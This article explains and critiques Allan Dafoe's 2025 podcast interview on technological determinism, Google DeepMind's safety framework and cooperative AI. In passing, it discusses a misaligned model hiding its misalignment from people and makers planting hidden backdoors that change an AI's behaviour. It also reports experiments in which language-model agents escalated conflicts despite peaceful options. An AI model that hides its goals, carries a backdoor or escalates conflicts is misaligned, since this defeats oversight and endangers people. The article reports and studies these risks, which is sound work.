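# Allan Dafoe's 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours on AGI safety at Google DeepMind

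## Who is Allan Dafoe, and what was the interview about?

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. Before joining in 2021, he studied why technologies spread and why great powers go to war, and was the founding director of a research centre on AI governance. In February 2025, 80,000 Hours released a long interview with him on its podcast. The nonprofit advises people on careers aimed at the world's most pressing problems.

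80,000 Hours released *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, episode 212 of its podcast, on 14 February 2025. Rob Wiblin hosted the episode, which runs for two hours and 44 minutes. Dafoe argued that military and economic competition pushes societies to adopt technologies they might have preferred to refuse. He also argued that AI systems need to be good at cooperating as well as obedient to their owners, and that Google's safety rules for its most capable models are more than empty promises.

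### When he said it, and for whom he spoke

The two men had recorded the conversation several months earlier. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, they mention both Nobel Prizes for AI work, announced in early October 2024. Dafoe refers to upcoming November meetings of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Wiblin treats Gemini 1.5 as Google's current model. He also describes the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules for severe risks from advanced models, as "just six pages" with a promise of fuller commitments the following year.

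That was version 1.0, from May 2024, and it is the version Dafoe defends in the interview. Google replaced it with version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, ten days before the episode came out, so his remarks about the framework are best checked against the 2024 text.

About an hour and 48 minutes into the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that Dafoe had so far been speaking "in a personal capacity" about work from before DeepMind, and would now speak as a DeepMind employee. The two parts of the interview offer different kinds of evidence. Dafoe's views on technological change rest on scholarship and historical cases, which readers can check for themselves. When he says that Google staff took the company's safety pledges to the White House very seriously, he is describing his own employer from the inside. That testimony has some value because outsiders could not give it, but it needs support from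 documents or from people with no stake in the matter.

Wiblin's dividing line is also rougher than it sounds, so the subject of an answer is a better guide than its timestamp to whether Dafoe is speaking personally. In the first ten minutes, well within the "personal" part, he warmly praises the heads of DeepMind and discusses a paper on AGI that he co-wrote while at the company.

### From technological determinism to DeepMind

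Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that his academic career had several phases. In the first, he became interested as an undergraduate in what shapes history, then entered a doctoral programme at Cornell that was prominent in the study of technology. He wanted to explain long-run regularities, such as the steady exponential growth in the density of transistors on a chip. People there told him that this was technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society in ways people can do little to change, and that nobody serious held it. He later wrote his thesis on the subject.

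Before 2016, as a professor at Yale, Dafoe studied the causes of peace among liberal states and reputation and honour as motives for war, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*. He also developed statistical methods for distinguishing causation from correlation and taught them to doctoral students.

Dafoe was at Oxford by May 2018, when he first appeared on the podcast. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, introduced him as director of the Center for the Governance of AI, then a group of almost a dozen people inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the 2025 interview already appears there in outline. Dafoe said that nuclear energy had been useful but never crucial, whereas AI would transform every sector of the economy, giving countries and companies far stronger reasons to develop it. He also listed dangers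 that required neither further progress in AI nor a malfunctioning machine: mass unemployment, markets dominated by a few firms, automated surveillance and repression, and sensors good enough to find the missile submarines that countries rely on to respond to a nuclear attack. He approvingly quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on the need to avoid a "harmful race to the finish".

The centre, now called GovAI, has since become an independent nonprofit, and Dafoe sits on its board. He is also a founder and trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on AI systems that are good at reaching and keeping agreements. In August 2026 the Oxford Martin School still listed him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

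"Frontier" in that title is, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, almost a term of art for large general-purpose models like Gemini. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. His team, which he called "quite small", had three jobs:

- **Frontier safety:** testing models for dangerous capabilities, forecasting when new ones will arrive, and working out how to reduce the risks. The Frontier Safety Framework grew out of this work.
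- **Frontier governance:** advising on norms, policies, regulations and institutions.
- **Frontier planning:** looking further ahead, to what more powerful AI may bring, and advising DeepMind, Google and the wider society about it.

Other groups at DeepMind do most of the technical work on alignment, which means making an AI system behave as the people who deploy it intend. Much of the work of Dafoe's own team is therefore advice. He did not describe any power to stop a release, so it matters who listens to that advice.

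### The case for advising from inside

Before 2021, Dafoe was already informally advising Hassabis and Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder. He gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for leaving a successful research centre to advise them from inside DeepMind.

One reason was access to decision-makers. Dafoe thinks that turning points in history depend a great deal on the character of a few people and the ideas available to them. He regards the arrival of AGI (roughly, AI that outdoes skilled humans at most tasks) as probably the most important historical development of all, and he expected Hassabis and DeepMind to have a large influence on it. Someone on the staff understands the choices such people face better than an outside adviser does, and meets more of the people making them.

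His other reason for joining was the quality of the leaders. Advising a company's leaders also strengthens them, so it matters whether they deserve it. Dafoe wanted to know whether they understood the full stakes and cared about safety, whether they had the technical and organisational competence to build what was needed, and whether they had the wisdom to make very hard decisions under uncertainty. Competence mattered because good intentions with "clumsy hands" can still end badly. He judged Hassabis and Legg extremely impressive on these counts.

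The point about access is plausible, and little seems to have been lost when Dafoe left GovAI, which by his account did even more good work under Ben Garfinkel. It is harder to tell how often inside advice changes a decision, and Dafoe gave no example of one that Hassabis or Legg would have made differently without it. His verdict on their character is weaker evidence, because he is an employee talking about his bosses in public. His argument is also in tension with his scholarship. If competition constrains companies as much as he thinks it constrains states, a wise chief executive has less freedom to act than the argument requires. The whole plan also assumes that the people he advises will stay in charge.

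On 5 August 2026 that assumption partly failed. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, including the development of Gemini. His title is senior vice president, not chief executive, and he reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. At the time, the company's next flagship model was months late, one of the leaders of the Gemini project had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the chemistry Nobel with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic.

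This can look like a defeat for Dafoe's plan, because he had bet on the judgement of Hassabis, who no longer runs the lab where Google trains its models. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu repeated the mission to build AI responsibly, but he named the Gemini roadmap as his "primary focus" and called for "absolute intention and velocity". The next day, in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) described a shift of leadership from London to California and gave rival explanations of why Hassabis had really stepped back.

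Hassabis presented the change as a gain for the questions on which Dafoe advises. Axios reported that he wrote to staff that he felt AGI was near and wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". A first sign of what that might mean came six weeks later, when Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described it as a forum for their own and outside researchers. Its subjects range from safety to giving everyone a stake in the growth that AI brings, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis and Legg helped write the introduction, and Hassabis contributed an essay on testing frontier models that had first appeared on X. However, the publisher's disclaimer describes the institute's essays as conversation starters that do not give Google's official view.

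Both readings can be right because they concern different parts of Dafoe's job. His team's long-range planning now has a chair who says he wants to spend his time on that kind of work. The safety framework and tests for dangerous capabilities matter most when someone must decide whether to delay or release a model. For Gemini, much of that responsibility now falls to Kavukcuoglu, whom Dafoe never mentioned in the interview. The loss looks larger than the gain by Dafoe's own standard of being in the room with the people who decide.

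The loss is only partial. Neither Nolan nor Axios reported any change to Dafoe's team, and he had worked under Hassabis for five years, long enough for the team to produce the framework. An employee is also better placed to win over a new boss than an outsider who was friends with the old one.

### What Dafoe means by AGI

Whether AGI is "close at hand", as Hassabis told his staff, depends on what counts as AGI. Dafoe had helped write *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper on this question. He told 80,000 Hours that the paper was meant to state rigorously what most people already meant by the term, and so get past the complaint that it means something different to everyone. In the interview, he defined AGI as an AI system "that's better than humans at most tasks".

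Anyone who uses this definition still has to decide which tasks to count, such as everything people do or only work with economic value. They also have to decide what percentage counts as "most". Dafoe mentioned 50% and 99% as possibilities and leaned towards a high figure, though not 100%, because a few odd tasks may take very long to automate and most of the impact will come before then. Finally, they have to decide which people "better than humans" refers to. Dafoe prefers people skilled at the task to the median unskilled person, since that is the threshold that matters economically.

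Because of these choices, two forecasters could agree on every technical fact and still give very different dates for AGI. A system that outperforms untrained people at half of all office tasks might arrive years before one that outperforms specialists at 99% of all paid work.

The term AGI covers a range of possible systems. Dafoe warned 80,000 Hours against picturing a single "human-level" machine with a person's mix of strengths and weaknesses. AI systems have long been far better than people at some things, such as chess, and worse at others, and he expects AGI to be just as uneven.

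Some critics think the concept of AGI does harm because it encourages developers to imitate human workers, and so replace them, instead of building narrow tools that complement them. Dafoe's example of such a tool is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which does something people could not do anyway. He has some sympathy with this view, but he doubts narrow systems will outcompete general ones. A language model trained on poetry, history and mathematics together tends to be better at each, so the best model for writing poems has often been the best for writing emails as well. He treats this as an observed pattern that could end. A coding model may not need much history, and developers might one day remove most of it to make the model smaller and cheaper.

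Dafoe also considered the rival term "transformative AI", which usually means AI with an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He objected that a narrow system could have that impact, so the term misses what is special about generality. He wants a term for the stage at which AI can take over most of the work that people do. Besides the economic upheaval, society then loses the safeguard that comes from having humans do the work. As a stark example, he told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on their fellow citizens, and that autonomous weapons could take that protection away.

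Many different systems would qualify as AGI, so Dafoe thinks it matters a great deal which of them people build and which abilities come first. This assumes that people can influence the outcome, and his own early work on technology gives reasons to doubt how much influence they have.

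## If competition drives technology, what can people still choose?

Dafoe says people can choose a great deal until someone stronger forces a choice on them. He developed the theory behind this view in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), an article that grew out of his thesis and opens with the question of who, if anyone, controls technological change. In the interview he explained the idea more plainly and tied it to a historical case.

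### Why some scholars see choice and others see fate

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several prominent writers described technology as a force with its own direction. Lewis Mumford called it "the Machine" and thought people had become its cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, the demand for whatever works best, and thought people give way to it under pressure even when they seem to choose. Langdon Winner wrote of technology as autonomous.

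A later generation objected that nobody finds evidence of this force in the archives. Historians who look closely at an invention find people with interests and rival ideas, many dead ends, and no certainty about the result. The bicycle, for example, could have looked quite different. The view that people's choices, ideas and interests decide what technology becomes is called social constructivism.

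Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the two camps rarely argued directly because they used different tools to answer different questions. Scholars who study daily decisions up close tend to find choice, while those who compare centuries tend to find determinism. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares this to a science of waves in which one group studies wind, another studies thrown rocks, and an eccentric reports that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because the eccentric cannot explain it.

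Comparing history to the tides makes determinism look a little stronger than it is, because anyone can check a tide prediction tomorrow, but history has run only once. Still, some long-run patterns need explaining. The economies of Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War. Farming spread across the world even though, on the evidence Dafoe cites, it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Its spread would be very odd if history were simply the sum of what people wanted.

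### How competition does the pushing

Constructivists liked to say that technology does not force anyone to do anything and merely opens a door. Dafoe's retort was that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The process has four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each group is free to use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or stronger.
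3. Through trade or war, that group's advantage becomes pressure on its neighbours.
4. The neighbours adopt the technology too, or lose resources to those who have it.

Dafoe pictures this as layers of selection. Individual psychology and local circumstances are at the bottom, followed by culture, then economic and military competition, with the natural environment at the top. A way of life can suit everyone who lives it and still fail at a higher layer because it can't support itself economically or defend itself. A society that wins every war can still fail if it exhausts its soil. The 2015 article calls the competitive part "military–economic adaptationism" and treats it as one case of a broader theory of selection that also allows for constructivist explanations.

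Dafoe says that competition shapes ordinary decisions even though wars are rare, because people anticipate defeat. Governments and companies imagine losing to a rival and reform before it happens. Aircraft designers do something similar when they test a wing in a wind tunnel, which lets them discard bad designs without building planes that crash.

Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it surely does not plan its cities around fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary can still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

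Anticipation makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. When a government buys a weapon out of fear, Dafoe can say it has internalised a real threat, and a constructivist can say it believes in an ideology of military greatness. The same documents would fit both accounts. Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had turned away from a useful technology and later met a rival that had not.

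### Did Japan really give up the gun?

Dafoe discussed Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who held power from 1603 to 1867. By his account, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten how to make them. Japan lived like this for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concluded that Japan's choice had lasted only as long as Western powers left the country alone.

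Much of this story matches *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College. Perrin drew the opposite lesson, that Japan had proved people can control technology. Even a friendly reviewer, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), doubted that a closed feudal society in a long peace could prove this.

The larger problem is that Japan never gave up the gun. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's claim since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. In one survey, villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. Villagers mostly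 used them against boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that people thought of them as farm tools for much of the period.

Dafoe was partly right. The shogunate restricted gunmaking to authorised smiths and paid them a stipend whether or not they produced anything, and output fell steeply. But Japan kept the technology and only stopped improving it, since there was hardly anyone to fight. According to Howell's *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (2024), the shogunate's collapse brought Japan's first large-scale conflict in two centuries.

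With the details corrected, the case is weaker evidence of how long a society can hold out against temptation, because it no longer shows a people renouncing a decisive weapon for 200 years. It is still good evidence that military technology stagnates without rivals, and that a society which falls far enough behind loses the power to set its own terms. Perry's advantage was his steamships and modern cannon, which he would have had however many muskets the villagers owned. The wind-tunnel part of the theory also has some support. More than a decade before Perry arrived, the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan was importing Dutch guns and urging reform so that Japan could resist the West.

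Historians also dispute how much technology explains in stories like this. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, compared Japan with Europe and concluded that stronger government drove military change more than the arrival of guns did. *Myths of military revolution* disputes the wider belief that Europeans made conquests overseas using weapons and tactics produced by competition in Europe, arguing that their expeditions lacked those weapons and tactics. Neither argument refutes Dafoe, whose theory is about whole ways of organising society and not just guns, but both make it risky to base a general law on one harbour scene.

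His British example also needs a correction. Citing the historian Thomas Hughes, Dafoe said that Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its ideas of local democracy, until the Second World War made them too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid. But Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build the grid in 1926, and the grid was operating before the war began. Britain replaced its local systems in peacetime because they wasted money. The example therefore fits the economic half of the mechanism quite well but offers little evidence about the military half.

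### What about technologies that people have held back?

In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argued for a much stronger determinism than Dafoe's, in which humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, and they think the only real choice is whether to speed this up or leave it to others. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, on different continents, both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for near-identical telephones on the same day.

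Barnett and colleagues address several obvious counterexamples to the idea that competition drives technology. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nobody clones humans, but cloning would give a country no advantage for decades or centuries. They say the fair test is a technology with no substitute and a large, quick benefit, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

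Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others could have built them but did not. Alliances, treaties and the threat of punishment changed what those countries stood to gain. Competition explains why the weapons exist, but to explain why so few governments have them, the theory must also include agreements that change the payoffs.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answered Mechanize point by point. He argued that useful inventions do not always follow once the ingredients exist, since the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. He also called the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because if people forgo a technology, defenders of the position can always say that it offered no decisive advantage or that its time has not yet come.

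The wheel is a good objection to Mechanize's argument but a weak one to Dafoe's. He claimed that societies without an advantage eventually meet one that has it, as roughly happened to the Aztecs in 1519, not that every society invents what would help it. His theory is still open to the charge of unfalsifiability, because "eventually" can cover any delay. To make it testable, he would have to specify in advance who the rivals are, how large the advantage is and how soon it will have an effect. Restraint should then last longest where the benefits come slowly, where a substitute exists, or where an agreement also binds the rivals.

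Other critics care less about whether determinism is true than about how it affects people who believe it. Dotson (2015) noted that scholars of technology have long recognised determinism's antidemocratic slant. *The inevitability fetish*, a recent blog post by jodi7768, describes the claim of inevitability as the ideological core of AI. If citizens think AGI will arrive whatever they do, they have no reason to ask for something else, and the companies building it escape blame. Mechanize ended its essay with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs, which does little to allay the suspicion that the claim serves companies' interests.

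Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people who want to change history need a realistic picture of what is possible, because otherwise they will spend their effort where the system pushes back just as hard. This is sensible as long as his account of competitive pressure is accurate. If it overstates the pressure, people will give up on things they could have changed, which will help make the prediction come true.

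In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit makes what seems the most important point, that humanity coordinates poorly now but could improve, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among the available technologies. Dafoe could accept almost all of this. His mechanism depends on rivalry between groups, so anything that reduces rivalry gives people more choice. Even where rivalry persists, people may still control how they use a technology. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre, reports that Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but "circuit breakers" vital.

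### Getting the seatbelt before the car

If people cannot stop a technology, they may still be able to change what arrives before it. This approach, called differential technological development, means developing protective technologies sooner so that they are ready before the dangers they guard against. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which doesn't depend on the combustion engine. Somebody could have invented it before the car and spared drivers decades without one. A vaccine developed before an outbreak works the same way, as would a cheap substitute, such as solar power that undercut coal early enough to keep countries from depending on coal.

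Dafoe thinks the whole field of AGI safety rests on this idea, but he doubts that it can work often, because it requires two things. First, someone must see two paths that are both viable with a bit more effort. That is hard, since anyone who reliably knows the next workable step in a technology can build a business on it, and others are probably trying already. Second, the same person must foresee where each path leads, including the further inventions each would make possible. People are bad at this even for technologies they already have.

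Timing also limits what people can choose. The basic methods for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them very useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was bound to find out what the methods could do. For similar reasons, Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how easily electric cars or wind power could have won decades earlier.

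Renewable energy is nevertheless the best case for the optimists. Drago points out that governments and investors supported it for years before it could compete, and that it now matches fossil fuels on cost. Both of Dafoe's conditions held, since the alternatives were visible and scientists had described the harm from burning coal and oil. The world also had decades to act, which may not be true of AI.

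To judge what the strategy has achieved in AI so far, Dafoe considered reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a scoring system to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the model to score higher. Researchers worried about AGI safety helped develop the method, but companies would have needed something like it anyway, because an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product. Dafoe guessed that it might have arrived two years later without the safety researchers.

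The date a safety method arrives matters less than whether it arrives before the danger it addresses. If the method also made AI profitable sooner and drew in money for more powerful models, the danger came sooner too, and the time between them may not have changed. Nobody has measured this, and Dafoe offered the two-year figure as a thought experiment. He still considers alignment research a very good bet. He advises putting the extra effort into problems that the market will not solve in time, such as a misaligned model that can hide its misalignment. Companies can sell today's products without solving that problem, and it may become urgent only when systems are close to AGI.

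### Can one company hold back?

The theory also makes predictions about a single company. Suppose a leading AI laboratory stopped training its most capable models because one of them had behaved dangerously.

Such a pause would count only slightly against Dafoe's theory if it lasted a week or two, because the company would lose little ground and would have its own interest in keeping control of its models. A year-long pause, during which competitors caught up and took its customers, would be a serious problem for the theory.

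A cautious company that expects to lose by holding back alone is therefore more likely to ask its rivals to accept a shared limit than to stop for long by itself. Google's own safety framework also relies on the hope of industry-wide adoption.

Companies would still compete under an agreement, though. If they limited one kind of progress, such as model size, they would have a strong incentive to compete harder on others, such as better training methods. What the agreement measured would therefore matter as much as whether companies were willing to sign it.

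### How long does a lead last?

Even a firm agreement among the leaders would not bind everyone else. Wiblin asked what happens when far more groups can afford to train a dangerous model. Dafoe cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. That is a ninefold gain over two years, which he rounded to ten. A model that costs $100 million to train today would therefore cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four.

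Dafoe still saw some hope, because a two-year-old model is much worse than the best one. Responsible developers might achieve what he called "the win condition" by staying ahead and using their better models to defend everyone against misuse of the older ones.

The two-year lead holds only if other groups have to train a comparable model themselves, and they may not have to. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and the company cannot then recall. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this was probably the most significant way for frontier capabilities to spread.

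Training cost therefore measures something different from the release gap, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. At Dafoe's rate, a $100 million model would still cost more than $30 million to reproduce a year later. No small criminal group could pay that, but it could use an equivalent model if a well-funded company had already trained one and given it away. The falling cost shows when many groups could train such a model themselves, which may be long after they can download one for free.

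Dafoe's win condition depends on how long the release gap is and what defenders can do in that time. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that defenders will win anyway because they can outspend attackers. Dafoe replied that this depends on how much it costs to prevent or repair each dollar's worth of attack. Defenders with a hundred times as much money as attackers have plenty if that cost is one dollar, but far too little if it is a thousand. In software, a few months may be enough, since companies can use the better model to find flaws and send out fixes before the weaker one spreads. A new pathogen would be much harder to defend against, because much of the damage would come before people could get a vaccine.

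## Why does Dafoe think alignment is not enough without cooperation?

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that alignment alone is not enough for a good outcome. A lead in AI protects everyone only if the people who hold it do not use it against each other, and he worries that they might, even if their systems do exactly what they want. He also made what he admitted was a strong claim, that with enough global coordination the world might not need to solve alignment fully.

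Dafoe first imagined that developers get 90% of the way to solving alignment. Their models behave well within certain limits, and everyone knows not to trust them beyond those limits. If countries cooperate, they can restrict the models to safe uses. He then imagined that developers solve alignment but the great powers remain rivals. Even if each power's AI obeyed it, the powers could still fight a devastating war or fail to prepare for a pandemic.

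The example of loyal AI in a divided world is convincing. The example of flawed AI in a united world is weaker, because people would have to know the AI's limits, and a model that hid its misalignment would keep them from finding out. It also assumes remarkable unity, since Dafoe pictured humanity appointing a reasonable decision-maker to weigh the risks, and a world that could agree on that person would have few cooperation problems left. Dafoe wants both alignment and cooperation, and does not use the claim to argue for less work on alignment.

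### Harm without a villain or a fault

Researchers used to divide AI risks into misuse, where someone sets out to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out structural risk, harm that comes from the conditions under which people use a technology.

The main example is the European railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that no test of a railway would have revealed the danger, because it depended on what each government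 feared its neighbours would do.

In the interview, Dafoe added the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rivalry led the American and Soviet leaders to risk nuclear war, even though they were legitimate heads of state acting for their countries and their weapons had no design flaw. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

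AI could make it easier for conflicts to escalate. Wiblin pointed out that an exchange of threats that takes human leaders days or weeks might take AI-run armed forces minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five language models tested escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available.

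Another experiment in the same report shows why developers can miss such problems when they test one model at a time. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without the special training. Each trained model had learned a good rule, and the danger appeared only when the two interacted.

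The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a drawback of the idea of structural risk in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. In one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples, an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018 even though it had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Competition explains why they were tempted, but they still made the choice, and a manager or regulator could have forbidden it. Dafoe's later account allows for people and organisations to be at fault, since he describes structure as making accidents and misuse more or less likely.

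### What cooperative skill consists of

Within a country, a government can remove a temptation like Uber's by regulating every company at once. No authority can do the same for rival states, so they have to reach agreements and keep them. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on AI that helps people and machines do this. They contrast alignment, which concerns the "vertical" relationship between a person and a machine that serves them, with cooperation, which is "horizontal", between parties whose interests all count.

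Cooperation starts with understanding what others want. Suppose one researcher will work on either of two problems as long as she has a partner, and a colleague cares about only one of them. If she does not know which, she may pick the other and leave them both working alone. A short conversation would prevent this. Communication gets harder when interests conflict. If two drivers are heading straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve, either can announce that he will not turn, and the other can pretend not to hear.

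Even perfect understanding and honest talk can fail if nobody can make a binding promise. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to keep to an arms limit or cheat. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, the results are:

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 1.5 |
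| **A cheats** | A gets 1.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by cheating whatever B does. A gets 1.5 instead of 1 if B keeps the limit, and 0 instead of −0.5 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 0, although both could have had 1 by keeping the limit. More information would not help, because each already knows everything in the table.

Now suppose A can bind itself to keep the limit if, and only if, B does. If B cheats, A will cheat too, and B will get 0 instead of 1.5. B therefore keeps the limit, and both countries get 1. A's commitment has to be conditional, because if A promised to keep the limit whatever B did, B would cheat and get 1.5, leaving A with −0.5.

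Repeated dealings can partly replace a binding promise. If A will never trust B again after being cheated, B gains 0.5 once by cheating and loses 1 in every later round. With these numbers, cheating leaves B better off only if the chance of another round is always below one in three. Rivals who expect one decisive contest have no such reason not to cheat, which is worrying in any race that people believe will be won permanently.

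Conditional promises exist in politics. Dafoe and colleagues cite a compact in which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same. Courts and constitutions make such promises easier to believe, but great powers would need something else to make their promises to each other believable.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI might eventually solve the commitment problem. In the most compelling version he had heard, from the researcher Carl Shulman, the AIs of two rivals jointly build a third. Each side checks that the new system has no hidden bias, and then both give it the power to decide. Wiblin objected that people often call for a solution to the commitment problem as if that were a plan, though humanity has never found one. Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on finding one.

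He also had a more modest idea, which was to let two AI delegates negotiate inside a sealed system. Negotiators often hide what they would accept, because the other side could use it against them, and so they miss deals that would suit both. The delegates could instead share everything, because the system would release only a proposed deal or a report that there is none. This could help even if neither side trusted the other, but both would have to trust that the system would release nothing else.

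The closest Dafoe came to a working example was the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project from 2024. A language model collected people's views on a policy question and wrote a statement of their common ground. Dafoe said it wrote better statements than the people the researchers hired for the same job. This is a useful result about communication among people willing to take part, but it has little bearing on commitment, because nobody had to keep a promise to a rival against their own interest.

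### A skilled negotiator need not be nice

Wiblin remarked that today's chatbots already seem friendly and cooperative. Dafoe replied that being nice is different from being skilled at cooperation. Someone who hires an AI to negotiate wants it to be loyal to them, and would soon replace one that generously gave away their money. The skill is finding a deal that both clients prefer to no deal, while each agent stays loyal to its own client.

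At the time of the interview, Dafoe thought it was an open question how good AI systems were at cooperating, because people mostly used them one at a time and seldom to settle disputes. Research had also leaned towards contests. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to studies of pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 2% in economics. Yet pure conflict is rare even among simple two-player games, nearly all of which leave some room for both players to gain.

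The Cooperative AI Foundation tries to redirect this effort with benchmarks, because researchers tend to improve whatever they can measure and compare. Hammond and colleagues describe a test of this kind, GovSim, in which 15 language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the score shows that a fluent model can be bad at cooperating, but it doesn't measure how well current models cooperate. A group can also do well on a test like this without any skill at bargaining, because the fish survive if every agent is naturally inclined to take few of them. A better benchmark would include greedy partners and situations that call for toughness, as Wiblin suggested when he compared the programme to the old game-theory tournaments.

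### Should AI learn to cooperate early?

Wiblin doubted that the field needed special effort, since an agent that cannot work with others is a poor product. Dafoe accepted that companies will develop some cooperative skill anyway, but he wants extra work to develop it sooner, as with alignment. That work again seems most useful where companies have the least to gain. A company can sell an agent that wins good terms for its customer, but it earns much less from a method of making promises that its competitors can also use.

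People disagree about whether AI should develop cooperative skill early. Dafoe asked listeners to compare an AI that is superhuman at materials science but an amateur at dealing with others with one that has the opposite strengths. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued for something like the first, though he noted that he could not speak for them. On this view, the AI would give people new materials and medicines but be too naive to outwit them. Dafoe prefers the second. He expects rapid technical progress to bring disruption faster than societies can adapt, and wants them to be better at solving problems together before it arrives.

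Dafoe says Paul Christiano and Shulman agree that advanced AIs must be able to cooperate but expect the skill to come with AGI anyway. He calls this expectation the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". If it is true, people can concentrate on alignment and let AGI solve the world's coordination problems, so being wrong about it would have serious consequences.

He gave several reasons to doubt it. Humans share a biology and want roughly similar things, and the citizens of one democracy can read another's newspapers. AIs might have goals that are much harder to guess. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubles their wealth or wipes it out, but an AI might be indifferent. Reading an AI's internal workings could help, but a negotiator has little reason to let its opponent do that. Even if it did, the AI's makers could have hidden a backdoor, a secret trigger that completely changes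 how the AI behaves.

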